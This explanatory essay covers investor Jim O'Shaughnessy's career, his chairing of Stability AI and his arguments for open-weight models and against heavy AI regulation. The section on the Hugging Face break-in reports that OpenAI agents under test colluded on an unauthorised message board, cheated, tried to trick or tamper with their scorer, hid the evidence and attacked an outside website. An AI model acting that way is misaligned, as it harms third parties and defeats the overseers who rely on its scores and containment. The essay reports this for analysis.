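# Jim O'Shaughnessy's AI optimism and the Infinite Loops podcast

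## From quantitative investing to AI, 1999 to 2022

Jim O'Shaughnessy is an American investor who spent more than thirty years picking shares by statistical rules and then became a public advocate of artificial intelligence. He founded O'Shaughnessy Asset Management, sold it to the fund company Franklin Templeton in 2021, and now runs O'Shaughnessy Ventures, which invests in start-ups, makes films, publishes books and produces his podcast, *Infinite Loops*. From 2022 to 2024 he chaired Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He believes that AI is a tool whose good uses far outweigh its bad ones, that everyone should have access to it, and that people working with machines will outperform machines alone. He is not a computer scientist, and he first developed much of his reasoning about AI as an investor.

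O'Shaughnessy has joined a debate that is partly about who gets to hold an AI model. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which O'Shaughnessy usually calls "open source", and then run or modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. Alignment, a term that often comes up in discussions of AI's dangers, is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

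### Testing rules on old data

O'Shaughnessy traces his method to a family dinner in St Paul, Minnesota, in about 1976, when his father and uncle were arguing about the man in charge of IBM. The teenager asked whether it might be smarter to look at what a buyer paid for each dollar of the company's earnings. They brushed him off, so he went to a research library and copied out figures for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average by hand. He returned to the question in his twenties with more data. In *Jim O’Shaughnessy*, an interview for the research firm Morningstar, he told Benz and Johnson that buying the ten Dow stocks with the lowest prices relative to earnings each year would have clearly beaten the market between the 1930s and the 1980s. He said the ten most expensive did perhaps a little better than Treasury bills.

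In *Jim O’Shaughnessy, O’Shaughnessy Ventures*, he explained the result to the money manager and broadcaster Barry Ritholtz using the example of a food truck. Nobody would pay $10 million for a truck that clears $100,000 a year, but plenty of shares trade at about that multiple.

Quantitative investing ("quant" for short) turns an observation like this into a procedure. The investor writes down a rule for choosing stocks, applies it to decades of old company records as though trading at the time, and checks how often and how badly it would have failed. If the rule holds up, the investor follows it with real money, without second-guessing it. O'Shaughnessy's best-known book, *What Works on Wall Street*, tested such rules on about half a century of records from Compustat, a database of company accounts. Some earlier academic studies, he told Ritholtz, had left out companies that later went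 bankrupt or were taken over, which makes almost any rule look better than it is. Some had also assumed that an investor could act on a figure dated 31 March as soon as that date arrived, when nobody outside the company would have seen it until May or June.

Following the rule was the harder part. Before the crash of October 1987, O'Shaughnessy's valuation measure stood at levels he had never seen, and he had taken his largest position yet, in put options, which gain value when the market falls. After one bad day, friends and brokers urged him to take his profit. By his account, he sold about a day before the crash, and he credits that mistake with making him a pure quant. In O'Shaughnessy Asset Management's *O'Shaughnessy 2.0* (2007), he attributed his success to having "never deviated" from his strategies.

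O'Shaughnessy's favourite evidence for keeping human judgement out of investment decisions comes from his first book, which showed readers how to clone a fund manager. The cloner measures how the manager's holdings differ from the market (cheaper, smaller, faster-growing) and buys whatever stocks fit that profile. In *Jim O’Shaughnessy on Infinite Wisdom*, he told Ritholtz (2025) that when his firm last checked, years earlier, every clone was beating its original. He was speaking from memory and gave no figures. His explanation was that managers decide under stress and "models don't get stressed". Ritholtz asked whether fees explained the gap, a fair question, since a clone that exists only on paper pays none.

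"Never deviated" means that O'Shaughnessy refused to suspend a model in a panic. His firm still changed its models often. It dropped the ratio of share price to book value, for instance, after his researchers digitised company manuals from before the Second World War and found that many stocks that looked cheap on that measure had gone bankrupt in the 1930s. People did the research and wrote the rules, and the machine carried them out. This is a narrower form of collaboration between humans and machines than he later recommends for AI, because it bars the human from stepping in when a decision is made.

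Machine learning appealed to him because the research half had stalled. In an interview with the financial futurist Dave Nadig, published as *Dave Nadig and Jim O’Shaughnessy Talk AI, Capitalism* (Neuwirth, 2023), he said the quants' "dirty little secret" was that their models were all pretty similar, having learned from the same data. Cliff Asness, who co-founded the much larger quant firm AQR, used exactly the same records as O'Shaughnessy. A traditional quant thinks of a rule and then tests it, whereas a machine learning program searches the data for patterns itself. O'Shaughnessy saw this as the next frontier for quants, and his first plan for O'Shaughnessy Ventures was a firm called Gray Swan that would use machine learning. He dropped the plan because the computing would have cost too much. By October 2023 he thought cloud services had probably made it affordable, though Nadig pointed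 out that the field had become crowded.

This reasoning has a gap. If shared data made the old models converge, a cleverer method that everyone applies to the same data may lead the new ones to converge too. New data would be a better way to avoid this, and one of his later projects seeks it with software that compares executives' voices on earnings calls with recordings of the same people speaking in calmer circumstances, and flags signs of stress.

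### "The Internet Contrarian" and Netfolio

O'Shaughnessy had an idea before he could make it work even before Gray Swan. In April 1999, with internet shares booming, he published a report called "The Internet Contrarian". He told Ritholtz he had predicted in it that 85% of the internet companies then on the market would leave it "feet first". Years later, in *Surviving the Meme Stock Bubble*, a conversation with Asness, he remembered predicting that 95% would either die or fall by 90%, with Amazon as his example of a winner that would fall that far. The two forecasts differ because a company can lose 90% of its share price and survive, as Amazon did.

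His 2007 account sets out the kind of reasoning he used but gives no percentage. America Online's shares had traded at 635 times its past year's earnings, and to keep that valuation the company would have needed to sign up a sixth of the world's population, at full price, year after year. People ridiculed the report. Whichever figure he printed, he was right about the direction, and the crash began the following spring. He agreed with Asness that he had been lucky with Amazon.

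In June 2000 O'Shaughnessy sold his two mutual funds, which held $250 million in total, to concentrate on Netfolio, his new online adviser, which built each customer a "personal fund". His quant models chose the stocks, but customers could remove any they objected to. If a customer removed Philip Morris because it sold tobacco, the next stock that met the criteria would replace it. "The era of communal bathing in the financial services industry is over," he said in InvestmentNews' *A new do-it-yourself fund*, and he predicted that personal funds would replace mutual funds. The consultant Geoff Bobroff told the same reporter that only 15% to 20% of investors wanted to make their own decisions. Investors had just put $131 billion into mutual funds in five months, 50% more than a year earlier.

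Netfolio closed on 14 September 2001, about a year after opening its service. It had failed to find funding, according to Financial Planning's *Netfolio Calls It Quits*. Financial Planning's *Netfolio Founder Lands Post With Bear Stearns* reported O'Shaughnessy's move to the investment bank, where he stayed until he founded O'Shaughnessy Asset Management in 2007.

He mostly blames the timing for Netfolio's failure. He told Ritholtz that the technology was not quite ready and that he had also made the mistake of selling directly to the public. His son Patrick, also an investor and podcaster, is kinder. In *Premeditated Success with Jim O’Shaughnessy*, he calls Netfolio a robo-adviser (a service that manages savings by software) 15 years ahead of its time. Bobroff's doubts about demand and the difficulty of raising money look at least as relevant. Like other young companies, Netfolio needed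 outside investors, and it was looking for them in the middle of the crash its founder had predicted.

After the 2008 financial crisis, O'Shaughnessy's new firm spent years building software for its own use, and Patrick suggested opening it to outside financial advisers. The product, Canvas, revived the idea behind Netfolio by letting advisers build a separate portfolio for each client, and it attracted Franklin Templeton's interest. Ritholtz, who praises Canvas warmly, discloses that he has more than $1 billion of his clients' money on it. O'Shaughnessy again misjudged what people would want, ranking tax savings last among Canvas's uses when they turned out to matter most.

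One lesson of the episode, which Ritholtz put into words for O'Shaughnessy, was that a bubble in internet shares did not mean the internet would fail to catch on. O'Shaughnessy had acted on that distinction in 1999, with painful results, and he can use it to answer anyone who treats high prices for AI companies as proof that AI itself has little substance. He drew the other lesson himself, telling Nadig that he learned "the hard way" from Netfolio how long a culture takes to catch up with its tools. This delay between a technology becoming available and people changing their habits to use it is called cultural lag.

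Cultural lag is real, but a forecaster can use it to excuse any forecast that has not come true yet. In 2000 O'Shaughnessy expected personal funds to replace mutual funds. In 2024 he told Ritholtz that in ten years people might be amazed that anyone had bought packaged products. Unless the forecaster says in advance how long the lag should last, nobody can tell whether the forecast is late or wrong.

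### The Great Reshuffle

Around 2017 and 2018, O'Shaughnessy began to fit these experiences into a larger thesis that the internet, remote work and AI are making long-established business and career models fail. He calls this the Great Reshuffle. He told Ritholtz that he had watched decades-old playbooks stop working and had seen how much this unsettled the people who relied on them.

O'Shaughnessy described the internet to Nadig as the first "universal variance amplifier" in human history. Variance is the statistical term for spread. O'Shaughnessy keeps a lot of his own money in very small companies, where variance is high. In *Avoiding major investment mistakes*, a conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg (2025), he said such a portfolio might rise 25% while the market stands still, or fall 20% while the market gains 12%. In this sense, the internet widens the range of what can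 happen to a person or an idea. It can give a worldwide audience to cranks as well as to people with odd talents. The internet also lets people change what he calls their digital zip code, joining like-minded people anywhere without moving house.

O'Shaughnessy concedes that not much changed for a long time. People shopped and socialised online and otherwise carried on as before. Then a generation that had grown up with the internet reached working age, and the pandemic pushed everybody else onto the same tools. He told Nadig that the pandemic had brought working from home forward by as much as seven years. That number is a guess. As evidence, he cited a friend at a large investment bank who said revenues had risen by about 40% because senior bankers could now meet clients without flying to Tokyo. Nadig brought up companies that had struggled with remote work and reportedly did well once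 they called their staff back. O'Shaughnessy accepted that the same change could suit some companies and harm others, which is a sensible position but a much weaker one than his claim that "all the old models are collapsing".

The models he has in mind often depended on controlling access to something. Film-making is one example. People send his company work shot on an iPhone that he would once have taken for a cinema trailer, and he expects AI to open film-making further, to people who never had a way into Hollywood. Corporate public relations is another example. He says audiences that spend their lives online can recognize evasive language and judge it more harshly than they did ten years ago.

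O'Shaughnessy puts his thesis into practice by funding talented people. He argues that for most of history, a genius could live and die without ever discovering their ability. Now that nearly everyone is connected, others can find such people, and he thinks this creates an obligation to find and fund them. O'Shaughnessy Ventures awards twelve fellowships a year of $100,000 each, with no conditions. The search still favours people who are already online and know how to present themselves, so "talent anywhere" somewhat overstates its reach, though that reach is certainly wider than it was.

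He was still presenting the Reshuffle in February 2025, when he spoke to the journalist Nick Gillespie (2025) in *Jim O'Shaughnessy*, and by then AI had become a large part of it. The venture firm Primary, which published *Jim O’Shaugnessy on The Great Arbitrage*, advertised an "AI-driven reshuffle" worth trillions in investment returns. In 1999, "The Internet Contrarian" compared share prices with decades of earlier ones, so he could say how similar booms had ended. He has no comparable data on what happens to whole industries when machines take over part of the thinking. He told Greenberg that forecasts are almost always wrong and that the cure for believing them is to read the ones from five years ago, advice that also applies to the Great Reshuffle.

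### Infinite Loops

O'Shaughnessy does much of his thinking aloud on his podcast, *Infinite Loops*. Its stated aim was once to equip listeners to navigate the Great Reshuffle, and is now to help them "upgrade" their "HumanOS", his term for the habits and emotions that people share. A new episode comes out every Thursday, usually a long conversation with one guest, and many end with O'Shaughnessy asking what the guest would do as emperor of the world. In *Infinite Media*, O'Shaughnessy Ventures reports more than two million downloads. The podcast's feed held 301 episodes by late December 2025, including some repeats, and the numbering reached 316 in 2026 with *Faith, Failure and Finance*.

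Infinite Loops covers many subjects besides AI. The fourteen newest entries in that December feed include conversations with two artists, an art adviser, a cheese merchant and a volunteer firefighter who writes books. AI comes up in passing in several, but only two have a guest whose subject is AI. The venture capitalist Jeff Bussgang discusses how it changes start-ups, and the researcher Ken Stanley discusses why ambitious goals can blind people to the stepping stones that lead to discoveries. The guests don't speak for O'Shaughnessy, though he adopts some of their opinions. For example, he cited Stanley when he told Ritholtz that his latest book had started on a whim.

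## Chairing Stability AI and arguing for open models, 2022 to 2024

On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, released an image generator called Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. The user types a description, and the program starts from random visual noise and removes it step by step, guided by the words, until a matching picture is left. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". OpenAI's DALL-E 2 made similar pictures, but people could use it only through OpenAI's own service.

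Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer had. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser, of the company Runway, and Robin Rombach, of LMU Munich, with leading the work on the model.

O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz that he already believed a few people should not control a technology this powerful, and that Stable Diffusion's release drew his attention to Stability. He said nobody had published a model with all its weights before, but the developers of BLOOM, a large language model, had done so earlier that summer. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes licences like Stable Diffusion's, traces that licence back to BLOOM's. Stable Diffusion was the first image generator this good that people could run at home.

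O'Shaughnessy became executive chair of Stability AI in September. On 17 October, the company announced that Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and his firm, O'Shaughnessy Ventures, had led a $101 million funding round (Stability AI, 2022). According to *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), the deal valued the company at $1 billion, weeks after smaller investors had valued it at $100 million.

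From then on, O'Shaughnessy stood to gain whenever he persuaded someone that open models were the future. He did not hide his post, and he said he had believed in open models before he invested. But when he predicted what companies and governments would buy, he was also predicting Stability's sales, so those forecasts need more outside support than his opinions about who should control AI.

Episode 128 of his podcast, an interview with Stability's founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, came out the day after the funding news. Infinite Loops (2022) introduced O'Shaughnessy as the company's "recently announced Executive Chair" and did not mention his firm's investment. *Emad Mostaque — The Future of AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) lists topics including alignment, the panopticon and "Why closed AI is a bad business model". Another is how open AI will lead to better outcomes for safety, which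 presupposes that it will. Both men gave their reasons for favoring open AI at more length in other interviews.

### The case for open models

The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. O'Shaughnessy uses the word for a world in which a few people control AI and, through it, everyone else. In the conversation with Nadig that Neuwirth published, he said such people would claim to have everyone's best interests at heart, and he did not want to have to trust them. He also worried that unequal access to machine intelligence would worsen existing inequalities of income and wealth. Mostaque made the same argument to the BBC in May 2023. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario*, quotes him as saying that "there shouldn't have to be a need for trust" if developers work in the open.

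Open weights do give this protection for models that are already out. Once people have copies, the developer can't switch them off or quietly change how they answer. But open weights don't give the public control over the next model. Training one takes computing power that few can afford, so even with open models, people could still depend on a handful of companies that own the computers. Mathews and Garfinkle report that Stability itself was behind on its Amazon cloud bills before the 2022 funding round.

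The gap between open and closed models therefore matters. Nathan Labenz raised it with Mostaque in December 2024 on his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*. Labenz cited a claim in a leaked fundraising document, which he believed came from Anthropic, that the leading developers could get so far ahead that nobody would catch up. Mostaque accepted that the most advanced systems might pull away, but he thought existing models were already good enough to transform everyday life if someone organised the data properly. That eases O'Shaughnessy's worry about unequal access more than his worry about control, since a few companies could still hold the strongest models. Open models can also keep up only if the developers who can afford to train them continue to publish the weights.

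O'Shaughnessy also argues that open models improve faster because more people tinker with them. He told Ritholtz that the release of Stable Diffusion had set off an almost immediate explosion of creativity. He compared it with Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the web, which has many programmers who each notice different problems. Stability counted more than 200,000 developers within two months of Stable Diffusion's release.

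The comparison with Linux is weaker for improving the model itself. A programmer can read Linux's code, correct a line and send the correction back for everyone to use, but nobody can read a model's weights like that. Tinkerers usually retrain a copy for their own purposes, which produces thousands of variants. The next big improvement still has to come from someone who can pay for a large training run. By late 2023 Midjourney, a closed rival, was updating its generator at what Mathews and Garfinkle call a "prodigious rate", and Stability seemed to them to be falling behind.

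He also predicted that every country would want an official national model trained on its own language, norms and taboos, and he hoped governments would offer it to all their citizens. Stability had just released a language model in Japanese, and he thought it fair to complain that AI was too centred on English. When Nadig asked whether people might use a renegade Japanese model alongside the official one, O'Shaughnessy answered only "maybe".

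This is hard to reconcile with his fear of a panopticon. A government that chooses the taboos for the model its citizens use has the power he warns about, unless those citizens can run a different one. Open weights would let them, so he had good reason to welcome the renegades.

Nadig also doubted that anyone could afford to give AI to six billion people. He half remembered an estimate that running ChatGPT cost about $100 million a month. O'Shaughnessy answered that small models on phones would handle everyday jobs, leaving the expensive computing to medical research and national models. He imagined an assistant that would use his sister's new interest in calligraphy to find her a course near her home in St Paul, and would order a birthday cake from a restaurant nearby. In October 2023 he expected such an assistant "maybe this year".

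O'Shaughnessy was too early about the assistant but right about the cost. In a December 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Mostaque was still looking forward to a Siri that "isn't stupid", but he said the power needed to match the original GPT-4 had fallen from 1,000 watts to 5. O'Shaughnessy expected Apple and the makers of Android phones to give such assistants away. Cheap models would then reach billions of people, but control of AI would be concentrated in two operating systems.

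### "100% open source"

O'Shaughnessy's forecast about companies was the one most relevant to Stability's own business. He told Nadig that large corporations would demand "100% transparency" and would not trust a closed model such as ChatGPT. He said Stability was "100% open source" but could still build a private model behind a client's firewall. He compared the business to Red Hat, which built a large company by selling support for free Linux software.

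There was already evidence against the strong form of this forecast when he made it. Nadig pointed out in the same conversation that many businesses had built their products on ChatGPT. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold closed models to companies on a very large scale. Companies seem to have decided that a contract and a good product were enough. O'Shaughnessy himself told Ritholtz that he used OpenAI's models and other commercial services.

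Stability's sales don't support the forecast either. The company took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024, according to a report in The Information cited in The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*. Poor management may explain much of that. Fortune (2024) found that by December 2024 the business had come to centre on licences and an API, which lets customers' software use a model on someone else's computers. Closed developers sell their models the same way.

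A milder forecast that some companies would want to know what went into a model has held up better. In August 2026, AAP's *The Entertainment Industry's Biggest Names Back Stability AI in Latest Funding Round* listed Universal Music, Warner Music and the games company Electronic Arts among Stability's backers. It also announced open-weight music models trained entirely on licensed recordings. But this is a press release, and record companies have a special reason to care about training data.

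Publishing a model's weights also provides only limited "transparency". A company with the weights can run the model on its own machines and keep its data there, which is valuable, but the weights are billions of numbers whose meaning researchers only partly understand. Mostaque conceded this in the December 2024 conversation. The most downloaded open models at the time came from the Chinese Qwen family, and he said nobody had "any idea what's inside that". He cited Anthropic's research on hidden behaviours that someone can train into a model and that later safety training fails to remove. He proposed publishing the training data as well.

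Stability's licences are not "100% open source". The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that an open-source licence may not discriminate against any group of people or any field of use. Stable Diffusion came with CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which allows commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses. The RAIL Initiative says its licences are not open source by that definition, though it considers them "open". If this were the only difference, O'Shaughnessy could fairly call the objection a quibble.

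In December 2023, two months after he made the claim, Stability AI began charging creators and small firms $20 a month for commercial use of its core models, and larger companies a negotiated price. Personal and research use remained free. In July 2024, the company also made limited commercial use free (Stability AI, 2024). People could download the weights throughout, so "open-weight" remained accurate. But unlike Red Hat, whose customers pay for help with software they are free to use anyway, Stability was charging for permission to use its models commercially.

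### Misuse, and Mostaque's even odds

Having a copy of the model on their own computers protects users from the developer, but it also protects those who misuse the model. ActuIA reports that Stable Diffusion leaked before its official release and that users of the forum 4chan were soon making nude images with it. Stability had added a safety classifier, a second program that checks each picture and blocks unwanted ones, which was on by default but could be turned off. OpenAI, by contrast, can cut off a customer who abuses DALL-E. When a licensee breaks an OpenRAIL licence, the RAIL Initiative suggests a friendly approach, then a request to the hosting site to take the model down, and a lawsuit as a last resort, but none of these steps deletes copies already on users' computers.

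Defenders of open models reply that outsiders need them to study these harms. Chinmay Hegde, an associate professor at New York University, makes this case in NYU's *Stability AI CEO steps down ‘to fix concentration of power in AI’*, citing continuing research on bias and unsettled questions of copyright. Mostaque adds that because Stable Diffusion's training data was public, people could find material that should not have been there and press developers to remove it.

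That is a good reason to give researchers access but a weaker one to give everyone the weights, since a developer could offer researchers access on conditions. The argument for full release has to rest on the fear of a panopticon and on a judgement that concentrated power is worse than scattered misuse. O'Shaughnessy makes that judgement easily. He compares AI with fire, which people managed with alarms and fire brigades instead of banning, and he says its good uses "vastly outweigh the bad".

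Mostaque also wanted open models, but he was far more frightened of AI than O'Shaughnessy was. He told the BBC that in the worst case AI "basically controls humanity", because a million copies of a capable system could replicate. He thought it more likely that such a system would find people boring and leave. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on AI more advanced than GPT-4, and he believes he was the only head of an AI company to do so. Mollman notes that Stability was meanwhile racing to release products and seeking a valuation of $4 billion. The two are just about compatible, because Stability's models were far less advanced than GPT-4.

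By December 2024 Mostaque put the chance that humanity would not survive, over an indefinite period, at 50%, and thought the odds were probably worse without AI. He gave no calculation, so the number is best read as an expression of alarm. He said he had signed the letter to get people talking, but that it was now too late for a pause because the world's largest companies had become AI companies and no country could risk falling behind.

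Mostaque worried less about AI running out of control at the big laboratories than in decentralised systems, such as a program that could already rent its own computing power. He agreed when Labenz summed up his position as controlled access to the most capable models and open weights for everyday ones. He also said his team had built an advanced speech model and withheld it because it was dangerous.

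The man who released Stable Diffusion came to believe that open access should stop above a certain threshold. O'Shaughnessy's slogan, "AI for everyone in everything", includes no such threshold. Applying the slogan is safer with an image generator than with a system that could help someone attack a power grid, because anyone who downloads such a system can try to remove its safeguards.

### How the chairmanship ended

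Relations between Stability and its largest investors worsened quickly. Mathews and Garfinkle report that by the end of January 2023, Coatue's board representative was telling the company to find a new chief executive. Lightspeed later complained that financial figures did not match what it had heard before. Both firms left the boardroom that autumn. Fortune (2023) explains that Coatue gave up its seat because Stability had taken money from the chipmaker Intel, a rival of AMD, in which Coatue held a large stake. On 24 October Coatue wrote to demand that Mostaque resign and that the company negotiate a sale.

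Mostaque held a majority of the votes, so nobody could remove him and he stayed. The board now consisted of Mostaque, two of his executives and O'Shaughnessy, who warned against control by a few while chairing a company that one man controlled. Mostaque could not control the models already on people's computers, which counts in favour of open weights, but the staff and investors had no such protection from him.

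Mostaque resigned in March 2024, saying he would work on the concentration of power in AI. Fortune (2024) reported that his resignation followed quarrels with investors and waves of departures among senior staff. In Stability AI's announcement, O'Shaughnessy thanked him for his commitment to "the open source movement" and expressed full confidence in the two executives who temporarily replaced him. That May, O'Shaughnessy talked to Ritholtz about the company's models and developers, and neither man mentioned its losses. Stability AI owed cloud providers nearly $100 million, according to The Decoder.

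Investors rescued Stability AI with new funding, announced on 25 June 2024. The company named Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual-effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive, and Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, as executive chairman (Stability AI, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024) attributes the $80 million figure to an unnamed source. The announcement quotes O'Shaughnessy as "Retiring Chairman", saying he was delighted to go on working with the company "as an investor". He kept his stake, and O'Shaughnessy Ventures was among the investors in the new round. He therefore still had a financial interest in Stability when he argued for open models after June 2024, though he no longer spoke for the company.

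## His arguments about AI risk and regulation, 2023 to 2026

O'Shaughnessy gave his fullest account of AI's dangers in his October 2023 conversation with Dave Nadig, which Neuwirth published. Nadig set aside the fear that AI might become conscious and develop a will of its own, because he thought nobody understood the subject well enough yet. But he said that "the control issues are real" and asked what ordinary people should worry about.

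O'Shaughnessy expected criminals to use AI to impersonate people. He had recorded about 178 podcasts by then, and a program could learn his voice from them. He expected swindlers to fake video calls too. A 90-year-old who sees and hears a nephew in trouble will probably fall for it, he said, because older people trust their senses and want to help. He also expected people to use faked videos in politics, corporate espionage and attempts to destroy competitors. Several companies he was involved with were working on countermeasures.

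Nadig suggested that O'Shaughnessy might be "a little bit Pollyanna" about AI. O'Shaughnessy denied it and said that anyone who promised no problems at all was not a serious person. But every harm he listed starts with someone who intends to cause it. When Nadig remarked that these sounded like problems with people rather than with AI, O'Shaughnessy agreed at once. "Technology itself is neutral," he said, adding that the human using it is what matters.

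### Fire and the bomb

O'Shaughnessy uses fire as his model for handling a dangerous tool, because people responded to it with alarms, exits and fire departments instead of a ban. He told Nadig that cooking gave our ancestors the prefrontal cortex that eventually let humans invent AI. (Anthropologists take seriously the idea that cooking helped the brain grow, but they dispute it.) In April 2026 he again compared AI with fire, and also with electricity, in *Why the Future Belongs to Curious People*, an Infinite Loops episode with the scientist and writer Samuel Arbesman. He said that "everything is dual use", meaning that people can use any technology for good or bad.

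Arbesman pointed out that people had lived with fire for a very long time before anyone organised a fire department, which he thought happened only a few hundred years ago, with Benjamin Franklin. O'Shaughnessy agreed, and later added that for thousands of years people had accepted such problems as "just the way it is". That is a fair point about progress, but many people died in fires in the meantime. Societies could survive learning slowly because even a great fire destroyed only one city, so the comparison is reassuring only if the damage from AI accidents stays similarly limited.

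Fire departments also spend much of their time on accidents. A frayed wire can start a fire without anyone intending harm, and the fire can then spread in ways nobody intended. So even if O'Shaughnessy is right that a tool has no morals, he could still be wrong that its harms come from bad users. Many of those alarms and exits also exist because building codes require them, so his favourite example of living with a dangerous technology depends partly on regulation.

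He had less patience with people who compare AI to nuclear weapons. He told Nadig that the only purpose of a nuclear bomb is to kill people and destroy property, so the comparison is "completely missing the point". AI does have many good uses and a bomb almost none, but people who make the comparison are often thinking of how much damage the technology could do, or of rival countries racing to build it. Nuclear technology as a whole is also dual use. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a warhead, which is why international inspectors visit such plants.

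### Rules, and who writes them

Nadig offered a better comparison. He had argued about this with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. Nadig said Russell preferred to compare AI with human cloning and the genetic manipulation of embryos. Societies have restricted that research even though it could do a lot of good.

O'Shaughnessy mostly favours gene editing. He asked whether people would really argue against it once CRISPR, a technique for cutting and changing DNA, could cure sickle-cell disease. British and American regulators approved the first such treatment within two months. He still wanted the field "heavily regulated", with "very bright line rules" about what people may do. He said that AI was "nowhere near that yet", that nobody was using it to redesign the human species, and that its current uses were narrow. He wanted to "be part of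 that conversation" if such questions arose.

So he accepts strict rules for at least one technology that he considers valuable and dual use, which means neutrality can't be his reason for leaving AI alone. In 2023, his reason was that he thought AI was not yet powerful enough in the relevant way.

He came back to the question in July 2025, in *Science, Complexity and Humanistic Computation*, an earlier episode with Arbesman. He had been rereading *When We Cease to Understand the World*, a novel in which the physicist Werner Heisenberg is so frightened by his discovery that he thinks of throwing his notebook into the sea. O'Shaughnessy asked whether people should "ring-fence" new discoveries. He ruled out both a panopticon and going ahead and "damn the consequences", and said he was looking for "the middle path".

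He did not say where it runs. Arbesman suggested deciding what kind of world one wants to live in and working backwards from there, and said that a lack of forethought disappointed him more than the speed of change. Later O'Shaughnessy asked what people should do if essential infrastructure is beyond human understanding. Arbesman replied that both awe and terror stop people asking questions. He recommended studying such systems bit by bit, collecting their errors as a naturalist collects insects.

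By April 2026 O'Shaughnessy was more worried about too much caution. He told Arbesman that the physicist David Deutsch had shown how societies collapse because they follow the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids anything new until someone has shown it to be safe. This is a reasonable objection to bans, but a much weaker one to requirements to test a system, report accidents or keep an off switch. A middle path would presumably consist of measures like these.

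He also distrusts the people who would write the rules. Reason summarises his February 2025 conversation with Nick Gillespie as covering what went wrong with AI policy under President Biden and what might go right under President Trump, "especially if special interests are kept at bay". One segment is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses the rules to keep competitors out. This is a real danger in AI. A large company can pay for lawyers and safety audits that would bankrupt a small one, and requiring a licence to train models could easily protect large companies from competition.

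But regulatory capture can also keep rules weak, and both investors and incumbents can do it. O'Shaughnessy had a stake in Stability AI when he spoke to Gillespie, and he has said he wants a seat at the table when the serious questions come up. In *How Writing Shapes Companies*, a February 2026 episode with Packy McCormick, who writes the technology newsletter Not Boring, he described a fight within the elite between an "Empire" and a "Rebel Alliance". He put the World Economic Forum in the Empire, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and himself among the rebels. But Andreessen Horowitz manages tens of billions of dollars, which makes it a special interest too.

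His reading of history reinforces his dislike of central authority. He told both McCormick and Arbesman that China's emperors suppressed inventions such as printing, while nobody in Germany's patchwork of competing states had the power to stop it. This is unfair to China, where commercial printers flourished for centuries. He is right that one ruler can block a good idea everywhere at once, but competing states, with nobody in charge of them all, will also find it hard to stop a dangerous one.

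### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, many of them open-weight. An agent is a program that does long tasks by itself, using a computer much as a person would. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses, and ran them in separate sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from one another and the outside world.

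Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, both organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved (opening of their report, reproduced by beSpacific, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

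An agent started the message board after concluding that it could not solve its task honestly. The investigators could read the reasoning that agents write out as they work, and found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious.

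The agents' goals came partly from OpenAI, which had given them hacking tasks and was scoring the results. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they made many efforts to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer. But no person picked Hugging Face as a target. O'Shaughnessy's 2023 list doesn't cover this kind of harm, because the user, OpenAI, did not want it.

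He could reasonably reply that people built these agents, trained them, set them to work on hacking and relied on sandboxes that failed to contain them. On this view, the break-in was still a problem with people, caused by carelessness rather than malice, and the answer is better alarms. He could add that most of the activity came from an internal model at a closed company, and that outsiders could investigate only within limits the company had agreed to, which is the concentration of power he has been warning about.

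This reply keeps the claim of neutrality but changes what follows from it. If the fault lies with developers who can't contain their own systems, catching swindlers won't help, and the obvious remedy is to regulate developers. Better alarms may not be enough either. Greenblatt relays OpenAI's account that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well the safeguards worked, so their findings don't show whether the alarms failed or people were slow to act on them.

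Whether AI has reached the point at which O'Shaughnessy said the conversation about rules should start depends on the test. If his test is whether anyone is using AI to redesign the human species, the break-in has no bearing on it. But he also relied on a description of AI as narrow, "an incredibly powerful tool for the human user", and seven hundred agents attacking a company that nobody had asked them to attack do not fit that description. By this second test, AI has reached that point, and he would have to find a new reason for waiting or say which bright lines he wants.

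### Why people worry

O'Shaughnessy also has a theory about why so many people are gloomier than he is. He told Nadig that bad news sells better than good and that we evolved to pay more attention to it, because we descend from the people who survived by running away when the bush rustled. In 2026 he told Arbesman that this bias, combined with a craving for certainty, leads people to dwell on the worst that could happen.

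His story about the bush supports the people who ran. Running away takes a few seconds and staying can be fatal, so someone who flees from ninety-nine gusts of wind and one leopard has behaved sensibly. O'Shaughnessy himself said that evolution had "good reason". How nervous we should be about AI depends on how likely it is to do serious harm, and knowing where our nervousness comes from doesn't help us estimate that.

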